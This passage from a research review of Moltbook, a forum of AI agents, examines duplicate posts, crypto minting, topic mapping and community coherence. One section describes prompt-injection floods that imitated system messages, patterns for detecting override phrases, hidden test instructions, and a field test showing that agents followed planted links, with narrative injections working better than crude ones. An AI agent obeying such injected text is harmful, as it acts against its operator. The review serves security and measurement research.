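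Another example comes from an agent persona called MizukiAI, whose title "Help my dream come true - uwu queen" appears on 413 posts, or 2 percent of the corpus. The clustering method split these posts into four clusters of 227, 82, 69 and 35, so the largest cluster leaves out almost half of the campaign. Cluster size can also overstate duplication. One cluster of 291 posts contains agents introducing themselves, and these posts are similar in theme but not necessarily copies.

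### Why messages repeat

Scripts are the most likely source of long runs of identical text. *Agents in the Wild* found one minting command 2,411 times under 136 agent names, about 18 times per name. The matching text does not prove that one person ran all 136 accounts, because a minting command has a fixed format that anyone who wants the token has to post. Shared names and timing are better evidence of coordinated accounts. Timing can also separate scripts from agents that compose their replies. Among the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl, 26 percent of the gaps between consecutive actions were under one second. That is too short for a model to read a post and write an answer, although an agent could prepare several messages and send them together.

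RosaBot returned to the same idea every few hours in slightly different words, as expected from a model that writes each post without access to the last one. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents generally as having no persistent memory across sessions. RosaBot's posts mention a file called MEMORY.md that it reads at startup, so it probably had some memory but no useful record of its earlier posts. By contrast, *Agents in the Wild* found 10,637 identical copies of a "contemplation" text associated with the account botcrong. A stored text or script better explains these copies, since a model writing each post afresh would usually change a few words.

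Shekkizhar and Earle tested how common self-repetition is by compressing pairs of comments from the same agent. If the second comment repeats the first, compressing both together takes hardly more space than compressing one. Their distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed length. It is near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for unrelated ones. The team averaged it over 30 random pairs per agent, using agents with at least ten comments. Only 3.6 percent of agents scored below 0.5, which indicates heavy templating, and 67.5 percent scored 0.8 or higher. The method is unreliable for short texts, as Shekkizhar and Earle themselves point out when they reject it for comparing comments with posts, so it may miss partial repetition.

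Many comments can be duplicates even if few agents are templated, because a handful of accounts wrote a large share of the comments. In *Agents in the Wild*, the ten most active accounts wrote 48 percent of them.

Some agents repeat an argument without repeating its wording. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, looked for this among agents that had posted political propaganda. They had two people judge whether pairs of posts told the same story, and chose an embedding similarity of 0.80 as the cut-off because the two judges never disagreed at that level. Of 347 agents that repeatedly posted propaganda in one community, 71 (20 percent) had at least half of their pairs of posts above the cut-off. Of 239 agents active in several communities, only 17 (7 percent) reused a story heavily across them.

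A model can also get stuck within a single message and repeat the same phrase until it reaches its length limit. Holtz counted short word sequences and found the sentence "i am so gay" repeated about 81,000 times. If that is the number of full repetitions, they make up over 3 percent of all words in the corpus, but they could come from a few very long messages. Holtz could not tell whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had posted the text deliberately. Counting the messages and accounts involved would help, since a malfunction should mostly affect isolated messages. Some datasets no longer allow this check, such as *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a public crawl of the first twelve days that replaces text containing repeated words or phrases with a removal marker.

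Agents that never copy one another may still write alike, because they run on similar models and read the same instructions and posts. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, measured this with embeddings of 13.5 million posts and comments up to June 15. The average distance between a message and the five closest messages by other agents in the same week was 0.32, compared with 0.50 for Reddit users. Identical texts have a distance of 0, so copying cannot explain most of this similarity. Over an agent's first four weeks, its distance from other agents fell by only 0.0024 a week. This trend was weaker and no longer statistically clear when the team compared older and newer agents in the same week. The average distance between an agent's own messages fell faster, by 0.013 a week, and one owner complained that an agent had begun giving "identical replies"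 to different posts.

### How removing copies changes other figures

An analyst can keep every message, keep one copy of each text, or drop every text that occurs more than once. Suppose that in the forum of 100 messages, the word "consciousness" occurs in 7 of the 70 unique messages and 5 of the 10 copied texts. The word then appears in 22 percent of messages if the analyst keeps them all, 15 percent if the analyst keeps one copy of each text, and 10 percent if the analyst drops the copied texts.

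Holtz calculates the shares for broad themes such as identity from deduplicated messages, but the 9.4 percent figure for the phrase "my human" from all messages, including duplicates. If a template as common as the top one contained the phrase, it alone would contribute 2 percentage points to that figure.

Removing copies also reduces the total used to calculate each share. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that m/general holds 63.4 percent of all posts, and that 64.1 percent of its posts are automated token minting. They calculate that its share would fall to about 23 percent without the minting posts, but they subtract those posts only from m/general and not from the forum's total. Subtracting them from both leaves m/general with 38 percent.

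Filters that target whole communities or threads can leave many copies behind. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* almost certainly keeps m/general, which isn't among the five minting communities it excludes and has enough comments to clear its cut-off. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 533,000 minting posts in m/general by March 9. If the crawl used in *Do AI Agents Gossip?* also captured them, they make up nearly a third of what its filter keeps as conversation. De Marzo and colleagues' filter against flooded threads also misses a template that appears only once per thread, even if an agent has posted it in thousands of threads.

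## Crypto promotion, spam and injected instructions

People use the word "spam" for several kinds of text on Moltbook that differ in purpose and need separate counts:

- A minting post creates units of a crypto token. Its intended reader is a program that keeps the token's accounts.
- Promotion tries to persuade readers to buy a coin or use a product.
- Flooding means publishing very many messages in a short time, whatever they contain.
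- An injected instruction is text written to make an agent that reads it do something its operator did not ask for. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

One message can belong to several of these groups. For instance, a flood of messages may consist of injected instructions, and an advertisement may ask agents to run a command.

### How minting works

Most minting on Moltbook follows a convention called MBC-20, which outside developers adapted from a similar one on Bitcoin. According to the project's page, *MBC-20*, an agent creates a token by publishing a post with its name and maximum supply. Other agents then claim units of it by posting short, specially formatted messages. A program called an indexer reads these posts and records how many units each agent has. Agents that link a crypto wallet to their account can later claim their units as ordinary tokens on a blockchain.

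*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found at least 29 tokens of this kind. The typical post is under 100 characters long and has a standard title, so an operator can set an agent to publish such posts with almost no effort. The indexer offers agents a reward or token for taking part, although Moltbook itself does not, as Zerhoudi and colleagues note.

It is unclear how many operators collected their tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses in posts and comments, 3,529 of which had a transaction history. In several cases they checked, the transactions were much older than the posts.

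### How much of the forum is minting

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted roughly 533,000 minting posts in m/general, or 41 percent of all posts in their 40-day corpus. The total share of minting posts is higher because agents also minted in other submolts.

Moltbook's own spam flag marks only 131,657 posts (10.0 percent). Even if every flagged post were a minting post, three-quarters of the minting posts in m/general would be unflagged. The flag rate therefore greatly understates how much of the forum is automated token traffic.

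Ayan counted token posts in every submolt, using a filter that catches minting posts, commands that launch new tokens, and posts that register wallets. The filter caught 1,378,864 of the 2,194,643 posts from January 27 to March 29, or 62.8 percent. On February 9, the busiest day, the share was 96 percent. By March, agents were publishing about as many ordinary posts a day as token posts.

A much smaller sample supports this estimate. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* finds that 57.3 percent of 1,500 randomly chosen posts are MBC-20 posts. The paper does not make clear whether the sample was drawn before or after the minting submolts were dropped. The share for the whole forum is about 57 percent if it was drawn before, and could be as high as 66 percent if it was drawn after. Either way, token posts make up roughly half of the corpus that the paper calls conversational, though it also reports gossip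 rates that exclude them.

Most of the agents behind these posts published nothing else. Ayan found that 63.7 percent of posting agents wrote only token posts, 32.7 percent only ordinary posts, and 3.7 percent both. Among the agents that did both and were active for at least a week, 59 percent shifted towards ordinary posts and 19 percent towards token posts. Ayan suggests that operators may have reconfigured their agents, perhaps because minting had become less rewarding. But minting fell across the forum after mid-February, so agents were likely to shift towards ordinary posts even if few operators changed their agents' purpose.

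Only 8.2 percent of token posts received a comment, compared with 61.3 percent of other posts. Token posts averaged 1.33 comments each, for a total of about 1.8 million, or about 16 for each token post that received any. Ayan attributes these comments almost entirely to the minting accounts' own automation.

### What removing minting does to m/general

The corrected figure of 38 percent for m/general, which excludes its minting posts, still understates its share of ordinary posts because the total includes minting posts from other submolts. Two of these, m/mbc20 and m/mbc-20, hold more than 410,000 posts in Ayan's data, nearly all of them token posts. Removing token posts from every submolt leaves 815,779 ordinary posts. About 472,000 of these are in m/general, or 34 percent of its 1,387,881 posts. This gives m/general 58 percent of ordinary posts, not much less than its 63 percent share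 of all posts, so minting explains little of its dominance.

Minting almost disappears from the topic analysis in Zerhoudi and colleagues' paper, which covers a filtered subset of 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments. Only 1.6 percent of these messages are labelled spam, and another 8.4 percent are labelled economics, the category for tokens and deals. Together the two labels cover 248,497 messages, less than half the number of minting posts in m/general alone. The filter must have removed most minting posts, unless the classifier put them in unlikely categories. Comments also make up 84 percent of the subset, which lowers the share of any kind of text that appears mainly in posts.

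### Promotion and links

Promotion is harder to count than minting because advertisements are hard to distinguish automatically from discussions of prices. The research institute Simula reports in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that nearly 20 percent of the posts it analysed concerned cryptocurrency or AI-driven finance. Some agents launched and promoted coins in a pattern typical of scams, in which promoters drive up a price and then sell.

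The published shares depend heavily on what a study includes:

| What the study counts | Source and text examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token posts | Ayan, all posts, Jan 27 – Mar 29 | 62.8% |
| Posts with a crypto keyword | *Agents in the Wild*, all posts, Jan 28 – Feb 5 | 55.5% |
| Posts about crypto and finance | Ayan, ordinary posts only, Jan 27 – Mar 29 | 10.6% |
| Messages labelled economics | Zerhoudi and colleagues, filtered posts and comments, Jan 27 – Mar 9 | 8.4% |

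"MOLT" inflates the keyword figure because it is both the name of a token and part of the forum's name. It appears in 44,094 of the 76,359 matching posts. Without it, the share would be between 23 and 55 percent, depending on how many of the 44,094 also contain another keyword. Many of the remaining matches are minting posts.

Ayan's 10.6 percent is the most useful figure for crypto talk in ordinary language, but it includes market commentary as well as advertising. That share is 86,164 posts, or 3.9 percent of all posts on the forum.

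Price and colleagues mapped which agents posted in the same submolts, and among the 100 best-connected agents they found a cluster of 14 that all advocated the cryptocurrency Nano. Several have the coin's symbol, XNO, in their names, such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. Li finds that crypto promotion came overwhelmingly from agents whose posting patterns suggest direct human prompting.

Promotion is also visible in links. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links from posts and comments. Of these, 48.4 percent lead to clawhub.ai, a directory of skills for OpenClaw agents, and 10.0 percent to moltbook.com. The research archive arXiv and Wikipedia together account for 0.18 percent. There are only 56,311 different links, so each appears about 17 times on average.

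Zerhoudi and colleagues also state that more than 80 percent of links point to the platform's own infrastructure, but their results do not support this. The two leading domains add up to 58.4 percent, and clawhub.ai serves OpenClaw users generally. The paper's 80.2 percent figure is the share of links that appear in comments rather than posts. Of the links in comments, 97.1 percent are in direct replies to a post, which is consistent with automated link-dropping. The top three agents posted only 3.8 percent of the links, so no small group of accounts was responsible.

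### The floods of January 31

*When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security research company 10a Labs, documents two floods of posts from the forum's first days. Both came from accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled. The first flood was 5,295 posts with a slogan about trading karma, 4,999 of them within one minute. The second was 1,884 posts that imitated system messages, which contain a model's standing instructions, and tried to get agents to upvote and follow accounts.

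An agent following the four-hourly checklist could not have posted at that speed, so a script must have sent the messages. The two floods make up 3.1 percent of the posts in 10a Labs' corpus, which runs from January 28 to February 13, but about a sixth of the nearly 43,000 posts Li counts for January 31. A study of the launch days would therefore find a much higher proportion of spam and injected instructions than one covering a longer period.

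After these floods, Moltbook introduced a test in early February to keep out non-agents. According to 10a Labs, humans can still get past it by solving it themselves or giving it to a language model.

### How researchers count instructions and attacks

Four studies give rates for instructions or attacks in general, and they range from 1.5 to 18.4 percent.

| Study | Text examined | What counts | Rate |
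|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | At least one word or phrase from a list of instruction cues | 18.4% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Behind the Prompt* | 370,737 posts | "Adversarial" according to a classifier | 12.8% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | 483,065 posts and comments | Text matching an attack pattern | 3.3% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | "Malicious" according to a language model, then checked by an expert | 1.5% |

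Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, measured how often agents use the language of instructions and classed 18.4 percent of posts as action-inducing. They divided the number of cue words in each post by its length and counted every post that scored above zero. A single cue was therefore enough, which made long posts more likely to count than short ones. The cues include "do", "use", "run", "should" and "how to", so "I do not know what I should write today" would count, although it asks nobody to do anything. The share is surprisingly low for such common cues, and the software may have matched a narrower list than the examples suggest.

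Manik and Wang also found that action-inducing posts drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts, which they interpret as agents enforcing norms. They identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky". If a post advises agents not to run skills from strangers and a reply agrees that doing so is risky, the post counts as action-inducing and the reply counts as a warning against it. Security posts are likely to contain both action-inducing wording and warning words, so subject matter alone could produce the pattern.

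The attack detector in *Agents in the Wild* searched for patterns associated with seven types of attack and found 15,915 instances between January 28 and February 5. The paper gives this as about 4 percent of all content, but it is 3.3 percent of the 483,065 posts and comments, and the share of messages with a match is lower still if some matched more than once. Attempts to trigger API calls make up 61.5 percent of the instances, social engineering (manipulating the reader by persuasion) 31.9 percent, and prompt injection 3.7 percent.

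The prompt-injection count is especially uncertain. It is about 590, but a separate scan in the same paper, covering the same nine days, reports 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents. The counts differ almost ninefold because the search patterns differ. The separate scan searches for stock phrases for telling a model to disregard its instructions, but also for "override", an ordinary word in programming.

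*Agents in the Wild* also reports that attack posts had an average score of 309, six times that of normal posts. Four posts account for most of this difference. Together they have about 2.77 million points, out of at most 4.9 million for all attack posts (15,915 times 309). The four scores may not reflect real votes, since one of the flagged posts describes a flaw that let a program vote repeatedly. Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl, which ended on March 9, contains no post with more than 7,858 upvotes.

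10a Labs used a language model to sort posts by type of harm, and a cybersecurity expert then reviewed those it marked as possibly malicious. That left 3,378 posts, including scams, attempts to obtain passwords or keys, and attempts to get agents to install untrusted software. The review makes false alarms less likely, but it cannot catch attacks that the model marked as harmless. If 1 percent of the 186,891 posts in the benign group were malicious, there would be another 1,869 malicious posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues use "malicious" for a broader category, which covers 7.2 percent of their filtered subset.

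The paper's "74 classes of malicious behavior" are clusters of similar texts, not 74 separate techniques. Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 75. The largest cluster, a trading scam, contains 6.1 percent of the malicious posts and came from two accounts. The second largest, also from two accounts, consists of predictions that civilisation will collapse, which are misinformation rather than a technical attack. The third consists of crypto scam links, with about 112 posts from 112 accounts.

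### Discussing an attack and attempting one

Keyword rules are unreliable on Moltbook because its agents often write about security, and a warning about a malicious skill uses much of the same vocabulary as an advertisement for one. Among the posts with more than 50 comments that 10a Labs clustered, the third-largest topic is the security of shared code, including incidents with malicious skills.

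The examples in *Agents in the Wild* show that the detector's categories group very different kinds of posts. One post counted as prompt injection reports the voting flaw and includes working code to exploit it, but the target is the forum's voting system rather than the agents reading the post. Another contains hidden text that asks agents to reply with a harmless code word, to test whether they obey. That is a real attempt to inject an instruction, though apparently for research. A third calls for the end of human influence, which is hostile but gives agents no specific command to carry out.

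To examine attack-related text, Zerhoudi and colleagues selected 587 different entries by searching for security terms and clustered them by meaning. Of the 206 entries that fell into a cluster, 122 concern the design of systems in which several agents work together, including how to limit each agent's permissions and check its work. Some of these discuss a system for offensive security. Another 67 show or describe the use of attack tools. In one cluster of 15, the same command fails every time because the agent left out a required setting. The other 381 entries fit no cluster, so these proportions may not hold for all 587.

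Post counts can also mislead when one operator repeats an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that found 506 prompt-injection attacks in the forum's first 72 hours, some of which tried to make agents upvote posts or follow accounts. The second flood of January 31 alone contained 1,884 posts with the same aim. Counting distinct texts and operators as well would show whether many people or only a few were attempting such attacks.

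### Whether agents complied

Most of these studies cannot show whether an agent obeyed. Manik and Wang had no record of what agents did after reading a post, and 10a Labs did not try to measure whether attacks succeeded. *Agents in the Wild* classifies 4.9 percent of the responses to attack posts as compliant, 7.5 percent as defensive and 17.0 percent as philosophical discussion. But a compliant reply shows only that an agent wrote something agreeable, not that it did anything else, and an agent that carried out an instruction without replying would not appear in these figures.

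There is only weak evidence that attacks have made agents leak credentials. *Agents in the Wild* reports 572 matches for the format of an access key, from 101 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched a much larger corpus for several specific kinds of key, found 18 matches and tested them. None worked, although some may have been valid when posted. Neither search shows whether an agent revealed a key because another agent asked for it.

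The best evidence that agents follow links in posts comes from a field test by the security company Zenity Labs, reported by the news site The Decoder. The researchers posted links in various submolts to a website they controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints (roughly, the machines on which agents run) had made over 1,600 visits to the site from more than 70 countries. The researchers conclude that agents had read the posts during their regular checks and followed the links on their own.

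The site only recorded visits, so the test does not show how many agents would have carried out a harmful instruction. Other automated programs that open links could also account for some of the traffic. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many agents saw the posts. Still, the test provides evidence that agents acted outside the forum, which the text of posts alone cannot provide. According to The Decoder, posts that told a story worked, while crude prompt injection did not. If so, detectors that search for stock phrases may miss the more effective attempts.

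## What agents post about and whether communities keep to their subject

Apart from token posts, agents on Moltbook write mostly about themselves, their software, abstract ideas and their own projects. Researchers broadly agree on these topics but rank them differently. Greetings are the most common topic in one study and agent identity is in another, while token commands make up three of the ten largest groups in a third. Researchers also disagree about whether submolts keep to the subjects in their names.

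### Two ways to map topics

The first method is topic modelling, which *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied to 106,136 post titles from the forum's first days. The software turned each title into an embedding, compressed the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and divided them into 150 clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with 150 provisional centres, assigns each title to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its titles, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The software then listed each cluster's most typical words. Two of the researchers read these words and some sample posts, named the clusters, and sorted them into six themes: agent identity and consciousness, tools and infrastructure, markets, community coordination, security, and assistance to humans.

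The last step depends heavily on judgment. The cluster "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement", for example, could go under either identity or community coordination, and the whole cluster counts toward whichever theme the authors choose. They report 100 percent agreement after discussing their differences, so other readers might sort the clusters differently.

The second method sorts posts into fixed categories. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, had two annotators label 100 posts independently, discuss their disagreements and settle on nine categories. The annotators then labelled the rest of a random sample of 381 posts. Their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

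κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of posts on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The language model GPT-5.2 then labelled the full corpus of 44,376 posts. On the 381 sample posts, it matched the human labels 91.86 percent of the time. But a sample of that size should contain only about five political posts, so this figure says almost nothing about how well the model recognises politics.

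### What each study left out

| Study | Dates in 2026 | Text mapped | Left out | Prominent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Jan 27 – Jan 31 | 44,376 posts | 35 posts the model could not process | Socializing, viewpoints |
| *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* | Launch – Feb 4 | 106,136 titles | Non-English posts, one-word titles | Identity and consciousness |
| Price and colleagues | Jan 28 – Feb 8 | 7,094 posts | 12,946 posts outside any cluster | Memory and identity, introductions, token commands |
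| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27 – Mar 9 | 394,221 posts, 2,100,589 comments | About 70% of posts and comments | Identity, viewpoints, technology |

Price and colleagues left 65 percent of their posts unassigned. Clustering methods that allow this keep only dense groups of similar texts, which favours formulaic messages. The 643 minting commands in Price and colleagues' largest clusters make up 3.2 percent of all their posts but 9.1 percent of the clustered ones. A long post on an unusual subject is much more likely to go unassigned. K-means instead assigns every title, however unusual, to the nearest cluster.

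*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* used a language filter that removed 11 percent of posts, so Chinese posts, the largest non-English group at 4.2 percent, could not form a cluster of their own. Its filter for one-word titles removed only about 2,500 English posts and would not have removed posts about minting with titles such as "CLAW Mint".

Spam filtering affects Zerhoudi and colleagues' results even more, since their filtered subset contains few minting posts. Adding back the roughly 533,000 minting posts from m/general would raise economics from 8 to about 24 percent, making it the largest category, and lower identity from 22.5 to about 18.5 percent.

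### The nine categories

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same nine categories as Jiang and colleagues, so their results can be compared directly.

| Category | What it covers | Jiang and colleagues, posts to Jan 31 | Zerhoudi and colleagues, posts and comments to Mar 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An agent's own memory, consciousness or existence | 11.1% | 22.5% |
| Viewpoint | Abstract opinions on philosophy, power or aesthetics | 20.3% | 21.4% |
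| Technology | APIs, tools, bugs and system integration | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Promotion | Announcements, project launches and recruitment | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| Economics | Tokens, incentives and deals | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Socializing | Greetings, small talk and networking | 32.4% | 8.2% |
| Spam | Test posts and flooding | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Politics | Governments, policies and political figures | 1.4% | 0.3% |
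| Others | Anything else | 0.6% | 0.01% |

Socializing is the largest category in the first column partly because many agents began with a post announcing their arrival. The floods of January 31 may also have inflated it. Jiang and colleagues found 4,535 nearly identical posts by Hackerclaw, about 10 percent of their corpus. The spam category is meant to include flooding but contains only 1,496 posts, so GPT-5.2 must have put at least 3,000 of the Hackerclaw posts elsewhere, perhaps because a single copy does not look like spam. The account's slogan includes "United", which is among the typical words of the socializing and politics categories, but politics has only 624 posts and cannot contain most of the flood. Removing the flood would lower socializing from 32 to 25 percent if all the copies were in that category, or viewpoint from 20 to 11 percent if they were all there instead.

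Jiang and colleagues also report that the forum quickly moved from greetings to a wide range of subjects. They measure this with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of posts in category k. Entropy is 0 if all posts fall in one category, 1 if two categories have half each, and 3.17 if all nine are equally common. It rose from 0 on January 27 to 2.55 on January 31. However, January 27 had only one post, and the entropy of a single post is always 0. On January 28, 24 of the 39 posts were greetings and small talk, so the starting point of the trend rests on very little text.

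In the second column, socializing drops to a quarter of its earlier share and identity's share doubles. Some of this may be a real change, but the two studies also used different kinds of text and different classifiers. Comments make up 84 percent of Zerhoudi and colleagues' items, while Jiang and colleagues labelled only posts. Using keyword counts, Chen and colleagues found that consciousness and identity held steady at 10 percent of posts until mid-February, which suggests that comments account for much of the increase in identity.

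Zerhoudi and colleagues trained their classifier on Jiang and colleagues' labelled posts. Humans labelled only a sample of 381 posts, not the whole set as Zerhoudi and colleagues state, so the classifier also learned from GPT-5.2's labelling mistakes. It gives each item the category of the nearest cluster, with 20 clusters per category, which works poorly for small categories. "Others" had only 260 labelled posts, an average of 13 per cluster, and a cluster centre based on so few posts will match only texts that closely resemble them. That probably explains why the classifier put just 268 of 2.5 million items in "Others", and it may have undercounted politics for the same reason.

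### How mixed the communities are

A community is coherent if its posts stay close to a common subject. To measure this, Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics, separate from the nine categories, and calculated the entropy of the topic mix in each of 863 submolts with at least ten posts. Entropy is higher when posts are spread more evenly across topics. It was 2.0 or higher in 798 submolts (92.5 percent) and below 1.0 in only 12. They conclude that nearly all submolts contain nearly every topic in similar proportions.

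The threshold of 2.0 is too low to support this. With base-2 logarithms, a submolt with four equally common topics reaches it, while 13 equally common topics would give 3.7. The team does not state the base, but even with natural logarithms, 2.0 corresponds to only about seven equally common topics. Most submolts clearly mix topics, but not evenly. In the median submolt, the leading topic accounts for 23 percent of posts, three times its share if all 13 were equally common.

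The choice of topic categories also makes submolts look alike. AI and technology is the most common topic in 79.7 percent of them, including m/philosophy and m/security. But when an agent asks whether it would still be itself after a model update, its post is about both philosophy and AI. If a classifier can assign only one topic and picks AI, m/philosophy looks off-topic. This overlap is a weaker explanation for m/travel, which contains no posts about travel, and for m/crypto, where cryptocurrency makes up only 23 percent of the content. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not apply their 13 topics to Reddit, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.5 percent.

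A reported 97.9 percent of agents never post in a community that matches the topic of their profile. Much of this mismatch is probably due to m/general, which has no topic to match. In the Observatory Archive, 155,566 of 179,062 agents are associated with m/general. It is probably so large because every posting example in Moltbook's instruction files names "general" as the destination. The profiles are not very specific either, since 62 percent describe the agent in terms of AI or technology.

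### Comparison with early Reddit

Di Ciocco and colleagues measured coherence without any topic labels. For each community with at least 50 posts, they embedded up to 200 post titles and averaged them to get the community's centre. They then calculated three cosine distances (1 minus cosine similarity) for Moltbook up to July 2026 and for Reddit in 2008:

- From each title to the centre of its community. This distance is mostly smaller on Moltbook, so its communities are more uniform inside.
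- Between the centres of different communities. The mean is 0.615 on Moltbook and 0.662 on Reddit, so submolts are less distinct from one another.
- From the centre to the embedding of the community's name. The mean is 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit, so submolts match their names less well.

In some submolts the first distance is close to zero, which is possible only if the titles are almost identical. Minting posts have standard titles, so submolts devoted to minting would have distances this small. Some of the uniformity may therefore come from templates rather than from a shared subject.

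The names may also bias the comparison against Moltbook. Many early subreddits had ordinary words for names, such as "politics" and "science", while Moltbook has names like "blesstheirhearts" and "agentfinance". An embedding model may represent such run-together words badly, which would increase the distance even if every post were on topic. This would not explain why the distance grew over time on Moltbook, since the names stayed the same.

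Di Ciocco and colleagues also tested whether users who comment in several communities choose related ones. They grouped communities that shared more commenters than expected by chance and measured how similar the content was within each group. On Reddit, the mean similarity was 0.609, compared with 0.344 when they shuffled the communities at random. On Moltbook, it was 0.426, compared with 0.347. Agents therefore move between communities with much less regard to subject than Reddit's early users did.

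### Agents that post in several communities

If the same agents write in many submolts, they may make those submolts sound alike. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five communities that have the same names on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, offmychest, technology and trading. The corpus covers January 27 to February 9, 2026, and contains 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit.

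They trained a classifier to predict which of the five communities a text came from, using only its words. It was right 60.3 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74.1 percent on Reddit. They also compared the 200 most distinctive words of each community. By their overlap figures, two Moltbook communities share about 101 of these words on average, compared with about 72 for two Reddit communities.

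In the sample, 33.8 percent of Moltbook agents wrote in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5 percent of Reddit authors. When Goyal and colleagues kept only authors who wrote in a single community, the classifier's accuracy rose to 80.2 percent on Moltbook but hardly changed on Reddit, at 73.5 percent. The average number of shared words on Moltbook fell to about 65, below Reddit's 81. The team concludes that most of the apparent sameness comes from the same agents writing in several communities and that agents' language is not inherently uniform.

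The first part of that conclusion is well supported. The comparison with Reddit is weaker, because the classifier may have recognised individual agents. Moltbook agents wrote an average of 14.8 texts each, compared with 2.3 for Reddit authors, and Goyal and colleagues show that agents are much easier to identify from their writing. When every author belongs to a single community, recognising the author also identifies the community. Unless the team put all of each author's texts in either the training set or the test set, this would raise accuracy more on Moltbook than on Reddit. Forum readers also see posts by agents active in several communities, so for them the sameness is real whatever causes it.

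The 33.8 percent does not necessarily conflict with Price and colleagues' finding that 88.3 percent of agents posted in only one submolt, because Price and colleagues include the many agents that posted only in m/general, and Goyal and colleagues' sample excludes them. Goyal and colleagues also count comments, which gives an agent more chances to appear in a second community.

### Whether agents adapt or sort themselves

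In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li and colleagues ask whether submolts develop their own language over time, and if so, how. They left out m/general and chose 42 submolts with at least 50 agents, 500 posts and eight active weeks, and an average of at least half a comment per post. These submolts hold about 12 percent of the archive's posts.

The average similarity between pairs of posts in the same submolt, measured weekly and fitted with a straight line, rose significantly in 12 submolts and fell significantly in eight, including m/introductions and m/memory. The other 22 showed no clear trend. Random samples drawn from all 42 submolts became slightly less similar over the same period, so the forum as a whole was becoming more varied while some of its smaller, specialised communities became more uniform.

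The steepest rise in uniformity was in m/usdc, which hosted a competition in February. Only 2 percent of its agents first posted there in the second half of the period. The submolt may have become more uniform because the competition ended and few agents kept posting.

Li and colleagues also compared vocabularies. They counted how often each of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in each submolt, and measured the difference between two such distributions P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

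JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2.

The measure of difference in word use between two submolts is 0 when they use every word equally often and largest when they have no words in common. Its mean over all pairs of submolts rose from 0.39 in the first week to 0.52 in the last, and 816 of the 861 pairs showed an upward trend.

Part of this rise may be a sampling effect. Two small samples of the same vocabulary share fewer words than two large ones, so the measured divergence rises when there is less text. If these submolts received fewer posts in later weeks, as the forum as a whole did, their vocabularies would seem to drift apart even if their language had not changed. The published method does not equalise the amount of text. The end date is also unclear, because the team numbers its last week 22, which is the last week of May, but gives May 6 as the end of its data.

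The next question is why some communities became more uniform. Agents might adapt by gradually picking up the language around them. Or they might sort themselves, with each community attracting and keeping agents that already write in its style. Li and colleagues favour sorting, for three reasons:

- Agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks mostly did not become more similar to one another. None of the submolts that became more uniform overall shows a significant rise among these agents alone.
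- An agent's first post in a submolt was already closer to that community's centre (similarity 0.47) than to the centre of a random other submolt (0.34).
- Agents whose posts were closer than the median to their community's centre stayed for 3.69 weeks on average, and the others for 3.40.

The first result is good evidence against slow adaptation, although few agents stayed long. It also fits Lai and colleagues' finding that agents barely moved closer to one another over their first weeks on the forum. The third result is a difference of only two days.

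The second result has other possible explanations. A first post about trading will be closer to m/trading than to a random submolt just because of its subject. Li and colleagues found that profile descriptions explained only 5.6 percent of the variation in similarity, but this does not rule out subject matter, because most profiles give little indication of what an agent will write. An agent can also adapt before its first post. Agents usually read the feed first, so the model may have a community's recent posts in its context when it writes, and it has the submolt's name. It could match the local style immediately, and the measurement would count this as sorting.

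Li and colleagues also found that submolts where more of the agents arrived late became uniform more slowly. This fits sorting poorly, because if well-matched newcomers made communities more uniform, submolts with many newcomers should have changed the most. The team suggests that a stable core of agents helps a community form its own language, but the agents in that core did not grow more alike either. The remaining possibility is that poorly matched agents left, and the evidence for that is the two-day difference in how long agents stayed.

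### How far the findings are compatible

A submolt can mix many topics and still be more uniform than a Reddit community. If its agents always discuss philosophy, security and markets in relation to AI agents, a topic classifier will find several topics, but the posts' embeddings will still be close together. Entropy measures only how mixed the topics are within a community, so two submolts can both be very mixed and still differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart most of the time, as one did in Goyal and colleagues' study.

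A community's posts can also become more alike while drifting from the subject its name suggests. In m/agentinfrastructure, which had the second-steepest rise in similarity, Li and colleagues found that general technical vocabulary gave way to the language of regulation.

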